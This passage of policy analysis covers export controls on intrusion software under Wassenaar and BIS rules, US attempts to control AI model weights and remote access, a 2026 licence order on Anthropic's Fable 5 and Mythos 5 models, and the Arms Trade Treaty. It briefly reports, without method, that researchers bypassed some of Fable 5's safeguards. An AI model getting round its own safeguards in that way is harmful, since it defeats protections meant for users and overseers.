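BIS tried to calm the resulting protests by publishing answers to common questions, and Bratus (2015), a computer scientist at Dartmouth College, examined many of them. BIS said that exploits, code that takes advantage of a flaw, would not need a licence. Tools for penetration testing, in which a company attacks a client's network with permission to find weak points, would need one if they delivered or directed intrusion software. Toolkits for generating exploits would also need one. Bratus objected that a toolkit may be little more than a collection of exploits, so the collection would need a licence even though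 none of its parts did.

Bratus had a more serious objection to the way officials separated an exploit from the know-how behind it. A researcher could freely send an exploit to the company whose software had the flaw, but might need a licence to explain why it worked, unless the researcher expected the explanation to become public. Without the explanation, the company might block that one piece of code and leave the underlying weakness in place. Antivirus companies had a different problem. They run captured malware in sealed test environments, and programs built for this purpose necessarily "communicate with" intrusion software.

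Automatic updates also posed a problem, since an updater may install new code past an operating system's protections. BIS said that the control did not cover updaters. Export Law Blog's *BIS Cybersecurity FAQs Reach the Right Result for All the Wrong Reasons* agreed with the answer but called the reasoning "nonsense", arguing that an updater is useless without other code to deliver it, and that this code would fit the entry. Officials also said that the control would not cover know-how for malware designed only to damage or destroy systems, because the definition did not describe such malware. The entry therefore seemed to include much defensive work but omit some of the most harmful software.

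### How much of the trouble came from the definition

At the House of Representatives hearing, Symantec, a large security company, said it then needed fewer than a dozen export licences and expected to need at least 1,000 more, each taking an average of six months to prepare. VMware, a software company, described a flaw that a researcher in Poland had found in one of its products. The researcher's employer was in the Netherlands, VMware's response team was in the United States and Canada, and the engineers who wrote the fix were in India. Sharing the details would have required several licences, including some for foreign colleagues in the American office.

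VMware's witness, Iain Mulholland, also recalled an arms inspection from his time in the British military. Russian officers arrived with a list of 36 missile launchers, counted 36 in the hangars, and were satisfied. He then held up a printout of about 40 lines of code for a notorious security flaw and said he could spread it with a photocopier. Vann Van Diepen of the State Department responded to similar doubts by saying that governments consider it worthwhile to control exports of dangerous microbes, even though microbes copy themselves and people can sometimes find them in their own gardens.

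Neither comparison quite fits. Software is harder to contain than a microbe, which is a physical thing that someone has to grow and handle. But the members were targeting companies that advertise, install and support a product for paying customers, not every piece of hacking code. A government can find such companies and require them to apply for licences.

American officials said that 31 members had already applied the same entry without apparent controversy, which suggests that the harsh American proposal was much of the problem. The entry belongs to the least sensitive tier of the dual-use list, where members have wide discretion over licensing, and BIS could have allowed many more exceptions. But the lack of controversy elsewhere is weak evidence, because no other government had asked for public comments, and Microsoft's witness said that 81% of the world's security companies were in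 the United States. Symantec said that members interpreted the entry in very different ways, and that it was holding back a product it had released in one country while its lawyers worked out what to do. A more generous American rule would also not have helped the researcher in Poland, who might still have needed a Polish licence.

The French entry suggests that a list may be able to define software by its function without including defenders along with attackers. It defined products by function, yet BIS received far fewer comments about it, probably because so few ordinary security products could meet all its conditions. However, it might also miss some of the surveillance systems that worried campaigners most. People who draft such entries can choose whether to risk covering too much or too little, but for dual-use software they may not be able to avoid both.

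### Back to Vienna

BIS received almost 300 comments on its proposal (Federal Register, 2021). Rights groups that supported the aim of the controls were among those that asked for a narrower rule, in joint comments published by the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2015).

BIS had consulted its industry advisory committees before the 2013 plenary, and they had raised no objection. Symantec said that, to its knowledge, those committees included no cybersecurity companies, and that the text they saw differed from the one the members adopted. Wolf said that officials had thought the control covered only a handful of products, and learned later that other people could reasonably read "exactly the same words" much more broadly. This is a serious failing in a control list, because exporters are supposed to be able to tell from the text whether they need a licence.

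In January 2016 Wolf told Congress that the next step would not be a final rule. On 1 March the commerce secretary, Penny Pritzker, wrote to thirteen industry groups that the government would take the matter back to Wassenaar, as the law firm Alston & Bird reported. Washington proposed removing the control on know-how. That December the American delegation failed to persuade all the other members to accept narrower wording. Because changes require consensus, correcting a flawed entry is as hard as adding a new one.

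The members agreed to a revision in December 2017. They replaced "operation" of intrusion software and "communication" with it with the term "command and control", which probably removed the difficulty over sealed test environments. They excluded software that only provides basic updates. They also exempted know-how that people exchange for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response", which means sharing it with whoever is responsible for fixing a flaw or dealing with an attack. National authorities kept the right to check that exporters who use the exemption are entitled to it. Hinck noted that the broad definition of intrusion software remained, and that it could still include legitimate tools with uses other than disclosure and incident response.

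### The 2021 rule and its licence exception

BIS published a new rule on 21 October 2021. It was due to take effect in January 2022, but BIS postponed it to 7 March, according to Mohawk Global's *Interim Rule for New Cybersecurity Export Controls Delayed to March* (2022). BIS's guidance on the rule, *EAR ‘cyber rule’ FAQs*, answers many of the same questions as the 2015 guidance, sometimes differently.

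| Example | Proposal of 2015 | Rule of 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| An exploit on its own | No licence | No licence |
| Unpublished know-how about an exploit, sent to a software maker so that it can fix the flaw | Licence | No licence |
| Penetration-testing software that delivers or directs intrusion software | Licence | Depends on the recipient and the use |
| Transfers from an American company to its foreign offices | Licence | No licence, outside embargoed countries |
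| Automatic updates | No licence, as officials read the entry | No licence, under an explicit exclusion |
| Published software | No licence | No licence |

Most of the difference comes from a licence exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, which lets companies export controlled items to most destinations without applying for a licence. It excludes embargoed countries and, with narrow exceptions, government users in a longer list of countries that concern the United States. In a smaller group of countries, including China and Russia, it also excludes private users unless they are American subsidiaries, banks or other financial firms, insurers or medical institutions, or if they are fixing a flaw or responding to an incident. Nobody may use the exception if they know, or have reason to know, that the recipient will use the item on a system without its owner's permission.

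An American company could therefore usually send a controlled testing tool to a private bank in Shanghai without a licence, but would need one to send the same tool to a Chinese ministry or to a consultant working for it. (Many testing tools also contain encryption, which can put them under an older entry with its own rules.)

This repaired much of the damage to defenders, though it took more than eight years from the original entry. However, *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021), by the law firm DLA Piper, describes the exception as "highly fact-specific" and useful for only a narrow subset of exports. BIS expected the rule to have minimal effect on industry. Both may be right, since a rule can affect few companies and still give each of them a lot of legal work.

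The revision also made the rule harder to verify. An inspector who examines a hacking tool cannot tell whether its export needed a licence under the 2021 rule without knowing who received it and why. The exporter judges this first, and officials may never review that judgement. An exporter can easily misstate the purpose of an export, and an attacker can later use a tool that a company sent abroad for testing.

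There is a further gap. According to BIS, running penetration-testing software from a server in the United States for a client abroad is not an export, and the regulations do not control services. The client can thus get the benefit of a controlled tool without ever receiving it. (AI models that people use over the internet raise the same problem.)

### Whether the control reduced the trade

Early signs suggested that sellers took the European controls seriously. In 2015, Privacy International's *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* reported that Hacking Team, an Italian maker of surveillance software, said it was complying, and that German authorities had received applications for export licences for spyware. Then someone hacked Hacking Team and published its emails. Microsoft's witness told Congress that Hacking Team had sold its software to Ethiopia and Sudan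 and that the Italian government had licensed it to keep selling. She gave no dates, so some of the sales may have come before the control applied in the EU.

Even so, the case shows a limit of the system. Italy was free to approve sales that other members would refuse, and the rule against undercutting is weakest for items in the least sensitive tier. Companies can also sell from countries outside the Arrangement. Israel, home of the spyware maker NSO Group, is not a member, although its law adopts Wassenaar controls automatically. Hinck reports that Israel tried to define intrusion software more rigorously in early 2016, then substantially reduced its licence requirements a few months later.

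The EU has since gone beyond the shared list. Its current regulation may require a licence to export even unlisted surveillance products if buyers could use them for repression, as Livingston's *The EU strengthens oversight of cyber-surveillance exports* explains. The European Commission issued guidelines for judging that risk in October 2024, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission publishes export control guidelines for cyber-surveillance sector* (2024). The EU probably needed this wider control partly because the listed entries did not cover the trade well.

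EU governments received 320 applications to export cyber-surveillance products in 2024, according to the Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore. Of these, 233 were for telecommunications interception systems, 46 for monitoring software and 18 for intrusion software. The intrusion software figure may be low because the control discouraged some sellers, but it could equally be low because sellers operate from outside the EU or do not apply. The count also doesn't show how many applications governments refused.

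Human Rights Watch criticised how little governments disclose about these exports. France, Germany, Greece, Italy and Spain refused to release their export data, according to Inside Telecom's *EU Failing to Curb Surveillance Exports to Rights-Abusing Regimes, Report Warns*. The Commission's reporting guidelines separate figures on types of technology from figures on destinations, which makes it hard for outsiders to find out which country received which kind of tool. Critics say the control did little to stop the trade. They may well be right, but neither they nor the control's defenders can prove their case from these figures. A university laboratory brought the Ethiopian case to light, and stolen emails revealed Hacking Team's sales.

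## Export controls on AI models, training data and remote access

Companies write intrusion software for a particular job, but many AI models can do thousands of jobs, so it is harder to decide whether a control list covers them. In 2026 Kolja Brockmann of SIPRI examined how the shared lists apply to AI algorithms, training data and trained models, and found that the rules are open to interpretation and that many governments are unsure how to apply them.

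### The list tests applied to AI

An AI item can fall under the lists as software or as technology. Software needs a licence if an entry describes it directly, or if someone "specially designed or modified" it to develop, produce or use a listed item. Technology means the specific information necessary to develop, produce or use a product. It needs a licence only if it is "required" for a listed item, which the lists define as being peculiarly responsible for the controlled performance or function. Technology can include blueprints, formulae, manuals and "models". But as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes, "models" has been in the American definition since at least 1996, so its drafters did not have today's AI in mind.

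Information in the public domain is generally exempt, and so are basic scientific research and software on unrestricted sale to the public.

Suppose an arms company is building a guided missile that recognises armoured vehicles, and the missile is on the munitions list. The tests give roughly these results:

| Item | Specially designed or required for the missile? | In the public domain? | Likely result |
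|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training algorithm | No | Usually | No licence |
| Labelled infrared images of armoured vehicles | Probably | No | Licence |
| General text corpus | No | Partly | No licence, unless the end use triggers one |
| Model trained on the vehicle images | Probably | No | Licence |
| General-purpose model trained on the text | Probably not | Only if the developer publishes it | No licence, unless the end use triggers one |

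The algorithm is required in the everyday sense, because the missile could not recognise anything without it. But it is not peculiarly responsible for what the missile does, because hospitals can also use it to train models that read X-rays. Brockmann expects most basic algorithms to fail the test for this reason, even when the finished model needs a licence.

The image set shows its intended use more clearly than the text corpus does. To make it, people photographed the vehicles in infrared, labelled each picture with the vehicle's type, distance and angle, and discarded unhelpful pictures. Brockmann argues that this kind of preparation often makes the intended use easier to see. Many arms companies also collect and label their own data, or pay someone to do it, which gives officials another sign of what the data are for. A text corpus gathered from websites, books and computer code has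 no such signs. If a developer keeps its cleaned version secret, the public-domain exemption might not apply, but the corpus would still fail the "required" test.

The general model is the one that probably needs no licence, although it can do more than the narrow model, which only recognises vehicles. It may be able to plan supply routes, translate intercepted messages and find flaws in software. It probably escapes control because the tests depend on what the developer intended, and the developer of a general model intended it for almost everything. The entry on intrusion software does not clearly cover it either. That entry applies to programs specially designed to generate such software, and a developer who trains a general model that can also write exploits has not specially designed it for that.

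Governments can also use catch-all controls, which apply to unlisted items intended for a nuclear, chemical or biological weapons programme, or for military use in a country under a UN arms embargo, but these depend on someone knowing about the end use. Brockmann accepts that export controls cannot cover all general data and models without seriously disrupting ordinary trade. He suggests that states publish guidance on how they interpret the two tests and add control list entries for specific sensitive uses, such as facial recognition.

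Even a narrow entry of that kind would face resistance. A 2025 SIPRI paper by Mark Bromley and Giovanna Maletta found that the EU and the United States had discussed new controls on facial recognition, but that states are often unwilling to control technology that is common in civilian products. Facial recognition is one such technology, since people use it to unlock their phones.

Export controls are also hard to enforce. Companies nearly always send algorithms, data and models electronically, and customs officers do not see these intangible transfers. Authorities may need specialised audits and digital forensics to prove a violation, and Brockmann adds that some companies and researchers do not realise that they are exporters.

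### The American threshold for model weights

In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration tried to control general models directly. BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which added a list entry for model weights, 4E091. The letter E places the entry under technology, so BIS was treating weights as information rather than software. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, the entry covered the weights of any closed-weight model trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, and exporters would have needed a licence for every destination.

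BIS wanted to control the most capable models, but capability has no agreed unit, so it used training compute, which it judged a reasonable proxy. Models trained with more compute had generally been more capable, and a developer knows roughly how much it is using, so it can tell whether it needs a licence without anyone judging how dangerous the model is. The formula for digital computers has the same advantage. The threshold was about double the compute used to train the most advanced models at the time, so it covered no existing model. The trillion-weight model in the earlier example, at $1.2 \times 10^{26}$ operations, would have been just above the threshold.

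The proxy also shares the formula's main weakness. As training methods improve, developers can get the same ability from fewer operations, and the number goes out of date. Training compute is also hard to verify from the finished model. An inspector can count the weights in a file, but would need the training records to count the tokens that the developer trained them on.

Companies headquartered in the United States or 18 allied countries and territories could have received controlled weights without a licence in most places, if the weights were going to a facility with specified security measures. Everyone else would have needed a licence, which BIS would have refused by default. BIS also claimed authority over weights trained abroad on advanced chips subject to American controls.

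Open-weight models were exempt, in line with the ordinary treatment of published information. Requiring a licence would have achieved little anyway, since foreign buyers can download the weights.

BIS also exempted closed models trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the best open-weight model, since it would have made little sense to restrict a closed model that was no better than one anybody could download. If matching the best open-weight model took $3 \times 10^{26}$ operations, this figure would replace $10^{26}$ as the effective threshold. Any developer in the world could raise the American threshold by releasing a better open-weight model.

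A company could also take an open-weight model, train it further in private and keep the result closed. BIS would have controlled the result only if the extra training exceeded $2.5 \times 10^{25}$ operations or a quarter of the model's total, whichever was higher. If the company had added $8 \times 10^{25}$ operations to reach a total of $4 \times 10^{26}$, the threshold would have been $10^{26}$. The company would not have needed a licence, even though it had added a very large amount of training.

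Exporters were due to start complying with the AI Diffusion Rule on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced in a press release that it would rescind the rule, as the law firm Pillsbury recounts. BIS called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a simpler one, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. The old text remained in the regulations in the meantime. BIS sent a replacement for White House review in February 2026 and withdrew it in March, as Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reported. BIS formally ended the rule on 19 November 2026 by removing 4E091 from the list. Because exporters never had to comply, the episode gives no evidence on whether a compute threshold for weights would have worked.

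### Eighteen days in June 2026

Thirteen months after dropping the general rule, the US government imposed export controls on two specific models by letter. Anthropic had released the models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. Both were the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to bypass some of Fable's safeguards, and the government learned of their report.

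On Friday 12 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, in line with the American doctrine of deemed exports. Lutnick wrote that officials feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia and other countries of concern might use the models, and he threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

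Anthropic had about ninety minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that the bypass was narrow and had turned up only minor flaws, and that the government was relying on verbal evidence to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people.

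Anthropic had an interest in playing the bypass down, but more than eighty cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting it. Reuters, citing a person close to the company, also reported that the government had tested Fable before its release and approved it. Relations between Anthropic and the government were already bad for other reasons. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put it on a national security blacklist. However, Anthropic had itself warned about the hacking abilities of its Mythos line, and Mayer Brown thinks the public record gave officials some factual basis for concern about foreign military intelligence.

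The government relented in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5. He had evaluated the "diversion risks" and found the safeguards appropriate, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The partners were more than a hundred American companies and federal agencies, according to Fortune (2026). Lutnick's letter did not mention Fable 5.

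On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable's users worldwide got access back the next day. By then Anthropic had trained an additional filter, which it said blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, at the cost of refusing more harmless requests. Lutnick listed three commitments by Anthropic:

- to detect and address security risks proactively
- to work with the government on protocols and standards for current and future releases
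- to inform the government of malicious activity

The department kept the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to keep its commitments.

This settlement goes unusually far compared with the AI declarations of 2026. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic also offered government testers early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, so someone outside the company can check its compliance. A breach also has a stated consequence, but Commerce alone decides whether one has occurred. Spencer Fane points out that the specific terms remain undisclosed and that the letter sets no criteria for reimposing controls and gives no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. Other governments and customers could not determine whether Anthropic was meeting its commitments.

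Foreign customers had no say in this. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that some European lawmakers described Washington's power to cut off access as a "kill switch". Governments that share this view may hesitate to accept an international arrangement that relies on American export law for enforcement.

The shutdown also showed how hard it is to keep a promise about who may use a model. Anthropic could switch its models off, but to sort users by nationality it would have needed to know who was making every request, and many requests come through other companies' software. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned customers that a foreign employee might reach the models through a sales platform, a coding tool, or an autonomous agent that calls them without anyone logging in. Often only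 the customer knows who the final user is, so an inspector checking such a promise would need the customers' records as well as the developer's.

### Whether remote access is an export

The June letter rested on a disputed reading of the law. When a programmer in Toronto sends a question to a model on a server in Virginia, the weights stay in Virginia and only the answer crosses the border. Lutnick treated this kind of access as a "release" of controlled technology, which would make it an export. BIS had taken the opposite view in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, which said that remote access to software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Companies relied widely on these opinions, which were still on the BIS website in June 2026.

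Lutnick cited two powers. The first, from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets the department impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used it. The second lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries. Mayer Brown calls it unprecedented to use a provision tied to named countries as the basis for a worldwide requirement covering every foreign person. It also notes that the letter did not identify any item for which the models were "required", which is the test for technology.

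The government could argue more narrowly that if a model gave a foreign user unpublished know-how for developing an exploit, the answer itself might count as controlled technology, wherever the weights were stored. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS may have been concerned with such dangerous outputs rather than claiming authority over AI models in general. This argument would support controls on particular answers, but it seems a weak basis for stopping a Canadian from using the model to draft a contract.

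Critics of the letter also point to the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give BIS power over remote access to controlled items. The House of Representatives passed it on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. The critics argue that if Congress thinks new authority is necessary, BIS does not already have it. Crowell & Moring (2026), a law firm, confirmed around the time of the vote that BIS did not consider cloud computing services to be exports. The critics' inference from the bill is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass a law to settle a doubt. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from an American think tank, describes the bill as clarifying the bureau's authority over rented computing power, which existing controls "do not clearly reach".

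The House text defines remote access broadly, as a foreign person's access to a controlled item over a network from somewhere other than the item's physical location. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, BIS could act only after finding that use of the item could pose a serious risk to American security or foreign policy. The Senate version covers "cloud infrastructure services", which IAPS thinks is defined too narrowly. The bill's effect on someone who only queries a finished model may therefore depend on which version becomes law. The bill was still pending on 25 June 2026, when FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026) endorsed it, and there was no sign of a Senate vote by early December.

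On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an American legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued the government and asked a federal court in Washington to vacate the directive, as The Next Web (2026) reported. Legion had built its platform on Fable 5 and argued, among other things, that the directive exceeded the 2018 act. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, so the court probably had little left to vacate. No ruling had appeared by early December.

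In November 2026 BIS avoided the question, at least for rented computing power, by issuing a rule on remote access to semiconductors that regulates the export or transfer of the chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a supplier needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go into a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters in China or other listed countries. Linked data centres count together towards this limit. The requirement also applies if a data centre changes its use after receiving the chips, and centres that already serve such customers above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence.

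The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance". Perkins Coie equates 26.9 million units with about 1,700 high-end AI chips of early 2025, so 12 million is about 760. If each chip sustains $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second, the rate in the earlier example, 760 chips would need more than ten years for a training run of $10^{26}$ operations. The limit is therefore far below what a developer needs to train a leading model, which leaves some margin if a Chinese company splits its work among several unconnected providers. (Whether anyone can monitor the chips after delivery is a technical question.)

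BIS also made claims in the rule about whether earlier data-centre deployments of this kind were legal, and Morrison Foerster calls those claims "contestable". The rule contains no general answer about the programmer in Toronto.

### The limit set by open weights

All these controls depend on the developer having something to withhold. Once it publishes a model's weights, the public-domain exemption generally applies, and foreign users no longer need the developer's servers to run the model.

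An export control on a closed model therefore achieves less the sooner an open-weight model matches it. If that takes three months, even a perfectly enforced control would keep that general level of ability from foreign users for only about three months.

Shared control lists would be much too slow for a gap of that length. The EU took more than eleven months to turn the Wassenaar changes of December 2024 into law, and open-weight developers would have caught up with the models covered by the entry long before then. The June letter took effect in ninety minutes because it left out the agreed definition that makes a shared list useful, one that exporters and other governments can read in advance.

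The AI Diffusion Rule would have had the same limit by design. BIS exempted closed models no better than the best open-weight model, so the entry could have covered only closed models that were better. A smaller gap between them would have left fewer models for BIS to control.

The gap probably varies by ability, and it may be longer or shorter for the abilities that worry governments most. In the June case there may have been no gap. Anthropic reported that Kimi K2.7, from Moonshot, a Chinese company known for open-weight models, could reproduce Fable 5's results from Amazon's report, finding the same flaws and producing the same demonstration of how to exploit one of them. But Anthropic also described Mythos 5, without Fable's safeguards, as better than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws. Even a short delay could matter a good deal for such abilities, because defenders with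 early access can repair their systems before attackers have an equivalent tool.

Export controls on AI models are still useful when some developers publish their weights, but only as a means of delay. The length of the delay depends on developers whom the controlling government may have no power over. If the United States forbade its own companies to publish advanced weights, Chinese developers could still publish theirs, and China does not participate in the Wassenaar Arrangement.

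A promise not to publish the weights of a dangerous model is among the easiest to verify, because anyone can see the download page. But the UN verification principles of 1988 called for evidence in time to be useful, and by the time the page exists, people may already have copies that no government can recall.

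## The Arms Trade Treaty and risk assessment before a transfer

Whether a control list covers an AI model depends largely on what its developer built it for. The Arms Trade Treaty adds a test of the buyer. Before licensing a weapons export, a government must assess whether the recipient might use the weapons for war crimes, repression or other serious harm, and it must refuse if too much risk remains. The treaty is legally binding, unlike the Wassenaar Arrangement, but each government assesses its own exports and no international body checks the result.

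### Membership and scope

States negotiated the treaty at the United Nations under a consensus rule. Small Arms Survey's *Breaking New Ground?* recounts that Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked it in March 2013, so its supporters took the same text to the General Assembly, which adopted it on 2 April by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. Wassenaar members have no such second forum when Russia vetoes a list entry. However, a General Assembly vote does not oblige any state to join a treaty.

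The treaty had 118 parties by August 2026, according to the ATT Secretariat's *Final Report* (2026) on the twelfth Conference of States Parties, the members' annual meeting. The parties include large exporters such as Britain, China, France, Germany, Italy and South Korea. The United States, the world's largest arms exporter, signed in 2013 but told the UN in July 2019 that it did not intend to become a party. Russia abstained in the 2013 vote and has never signed. Israel and Turkey have signed but not ratified. Growth has slowed, and only Vanuatu and Ecuador joined in the year before the August conference.

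Of the two leading AI powers, therefore, only China belongs to the treaty and only the United States belongs to Wassenaar. An AI arrangement that adopted either membership list would start without one of them.

The treaty covers eight categories of conventional arms: battle tanks, armoured combat vehicles, large-calibre artillery, combat aircraft, attack helicopters, warships, missiles and their launchers, and small arms and light weapons. Parties must regulate exports, imports, transit, trans-shipment and brokering, which the treaty collectively calls "transfer". The treaty does not apply when a state sends weapons to its own forces abroad, as long as it still owns them.

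Articles 3 and 4 extend the treaty to ammunition and to parts and components. A government must assess the risk before it licenses their export but, unlike with weapons, does not have to report the export or keep a record of it. Small Arms Survey attributes this compromise to opposition from Russia, the United States and others, mainly over ammunition. Parts fall under the treaty only if the export is "in a form that provides the capability to assemble" one of the eight kinds of weapon.

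For the seven heavier categories, national definitions must cover at least what the UN Register of Conventional Arms, a voluntary reporting system, covered when the treaty entered into force in December 2014. Governments therefore know exactly what the minimum is, but it stays the same when engineers invent a new kind of weapon. The treaty encourages parties to control more than the minimum. The August 2026 conference asked a working group to continue its discussions on scope and national control lists. The Philippines had proposed language on drones, autonomous drones and emerging technologies, but the conference took no decision on it.

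### The decision an exporting government must make

Article 6 contains three absolute prohibitions, which apply to every kind of transfer. A government may not authorise a transfer that would violate a UN arms embargo or another binding Security Council measure. It also may not authorise one that would violate its obligations under other treaties it has joined. Richardson (2026), in guidance for the campaign coalition Control Arms, advises governments to take a wide view of which treaties are relevant, because a mistake would put them in breach of two treaties.

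The third prohibition bars a transfer if the government "has knowledge at the time of authorization" that the recipient would use the items for genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes, including attacks directed against civilians. Lustgarten (2015), in *The Arms Trade Treaty*, notes that an earlier draft banned only transfers made "for the purpose of facilitating" such crimes, so it would have applied only to suppliers who were active accomplices. The knowledge test is wider, but it is unclear whether it means what officials actually knew or what they ought to have known. Lustgarten thinks a "reasonable likelihood" test would have been more rigorous.

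If none of the prohibitions applies, an export goes on to the assessment in Article 7. The English text, as printed in the Tractatenblad's *Wapenhandelsverdrag* (2013), the Dutch government's treaty series, requires an "objective and non-discriminatory" assessment. Officials consider whether the arms would contribute to peace and security or undermine it. They also consider whether anyone could use the arms to commit or facilitate:

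- a serious violation of international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war
- a serious violation of human rights law
- terrorism or transnational organised crime, as defined in treaties the exporting state has joined

They must take into account the risk of serious gender-based violence and of serious violence against women and children. Next, they consider whether any measures could reduce the risks, such as a joint programme with the importing state. If they then find an "overriding risk" of any of the harms, they must refuse the licence.

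### The dispute over "overriding"

The treaty does not define "overriding", and governments disagree about how much risk the term allows. Under one interpretation, officials weigh the possible harm against the good the export might do, and refuse only if the harm is greater. The ordinary meaning of the word gives this some support, as does the treaty's instruction to consider whether the arms would contribute to peace and security.

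When they ratified the treaty, Switzerland and Liechtenstein declared that they would refuse an export if any of the listed harms was more likely than not, after allowing for safeguards. New Zealand declared that it would refuse if there was a "substantial" risk, which seems a lower bar for refusal.

Suppose officials conclude that, even with safeguards, there is a 30% chance that the buyer will use the weapons to commit a serious violation. The Swiss interpretation would allow them to license the export, but New Zealand's would probably require them to refuse. If they weigh harm against benefit, the answer depends on how much they think the weapons would help to deter a war. An inspector who could read the whole file might therefore still be unable to say whether the government had broken the treaty.

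The wording of the refusal clause fits a weighing of harm against benefit less well than supporters of that reading suggest. The clause refers to an overriding risk of "any of the negative consequences", which implies that a benefit to regional security cannot cancel out a likely war crime. But if "overriding" means only "substantial", it is hard to see why the negotiators chose such an unusual word.

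EU countries also have common rules under which they refuse an export if there is a "clear risk" that the buyer will use it in serious violations of humanitarian law. Britain applies the same test under its own export criteria. This test is more definite than the treaty's "overriding" risk, although officials still have to judge which risks are clear. *Prohibitions and Export Assessment*, a study from GCSP, a security policy centre in Geneva, recommends a transparent threshold for refusals.

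### Diversion, records and reports

Under Article 11, an exporting government must assess the risk of diversion and try to prevent it. It can examine the companies involved, demand certificates or assurances about the end user, or refuse the export. A party that detects a diversion must take "appropriate measures", which may include warning other affected states. These duties cover the eight categories of arms, but not ammunition or parts exported separately.

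Exporting states must keep records of the licences they issue, or of the arms they actually export, for at least ten years. Article 13 requires each party to submit an initial report on its laws and control system, then a report by 31 May each year on the previous calendar year's exports and imports of arms in the eight categories. Parties may leave out commercially sensitive or national security information.

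The annual report does not have to mention refusals or explain how the government assessed the exports it approved. A party can therefore submit a complete report every year without revealing anything about the assessment, its most important obligation.

A party promises to refuse certain transfers and assess the rest, and it reports on itself. The secretariat collects the reports and passes them to the other parties, but it cannot inspect licences or demand a file. The exporting government decides whether a risk is overriding. If another party disagrees, the two must consult, and they can go to arbitration only if both agree. The conference can discuss the treaty's interpretation and implementation. According to SIPRI, it held difficult discussions in 2025 on arms for Israel and for the warring parties in Sudan. But the treaty sets no penalty for breaches.

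### Reporting since 2015

Nijs (2026), in *Status of Reporting*, gave the August conference the secretariat's latest figures.

| Year of transfers | Reports submitted by the next conference | Reports submitted by August 2026 | Submitted reports not made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 72% | 87% | 8% |
| 2018 | 60% | 78% | 22% |
| 2020 | 54% | 75% | 35% |
| 2022 | 58% | 73% | 33% |
| 2024 | 64% | 69% | 31% |
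| 2025 | 61% | 61% | 30% |

The fall from 87% to 61% overstates the decline, because governments have had ten years to send late reports for 2015 and only three months for 2025. The rate at the following conference is a fairer comparison. It dropped from 72% to 54% in the first two years and has mostly stayed between 54% and 64% since.

New members also lower the average reporting rate, since many of them lack an established control system. According to the ATT Working Group on Transparency and Reporting's *Chair's Report to CSP12* (2026), 83% of the 61 early members that were already due to report for 2015 had reported for 2024 by March 2026, compared with 68% of all parties.

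Outsiders may still learn very little from a submitted report. The secretariat had 70 of the 115 reports due for 2025, but about 21 of them were available only to other governments. The public could therefore read reports from roughly 49 states, or 43% of those that owed one. Control Arms' *Transparency and Reporting* (2026) judged that only 23% of parties had sent a report for 2024 with enough detail to be meaningfully transparent. *The 2026 Report* (2026), from the coalition's ATT Monitor project, says that this share and the overall reporting rate for 2024 were both the lowest the project had recorded.

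Some of the secrecy looks unnecessary. According to the Stimson Center's *Private ATT Reporting* (2025), at least 83% of the states that kept their initial reports private had published information about their control systems in another UN report. Delegates to the working group mostly blamed missing reports on staff shortages and poor coordination between ministries. The secretariat has an online platform for exchanging information, but parties have never used it for that, and most of the states that answered a survey said they had not known about it or what it was for. This suggests neglect more than deliberate concealment, although a government that wanted to hide information could also miss a deadline and blame a lack of staff.

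The August conference "reiterated its expectation" that parties would promptly submit all outstanding reports. It encouraged states with difficulties to apply for help from the treaty's trust fund, and it supported an informal group of volunteers to advise the secretariat on its reporting tools. It also took note of draft elements for a five-year strategy, which the parties had agreed in 2025 to draw up and are to consider for adoption in August 2027. The decisions on reporting set no new deadline and no consequence for missing one. (The Paris Agreement, by contrast, sends national reports to independent experts for review.)

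### What judges did with the F-35 cases

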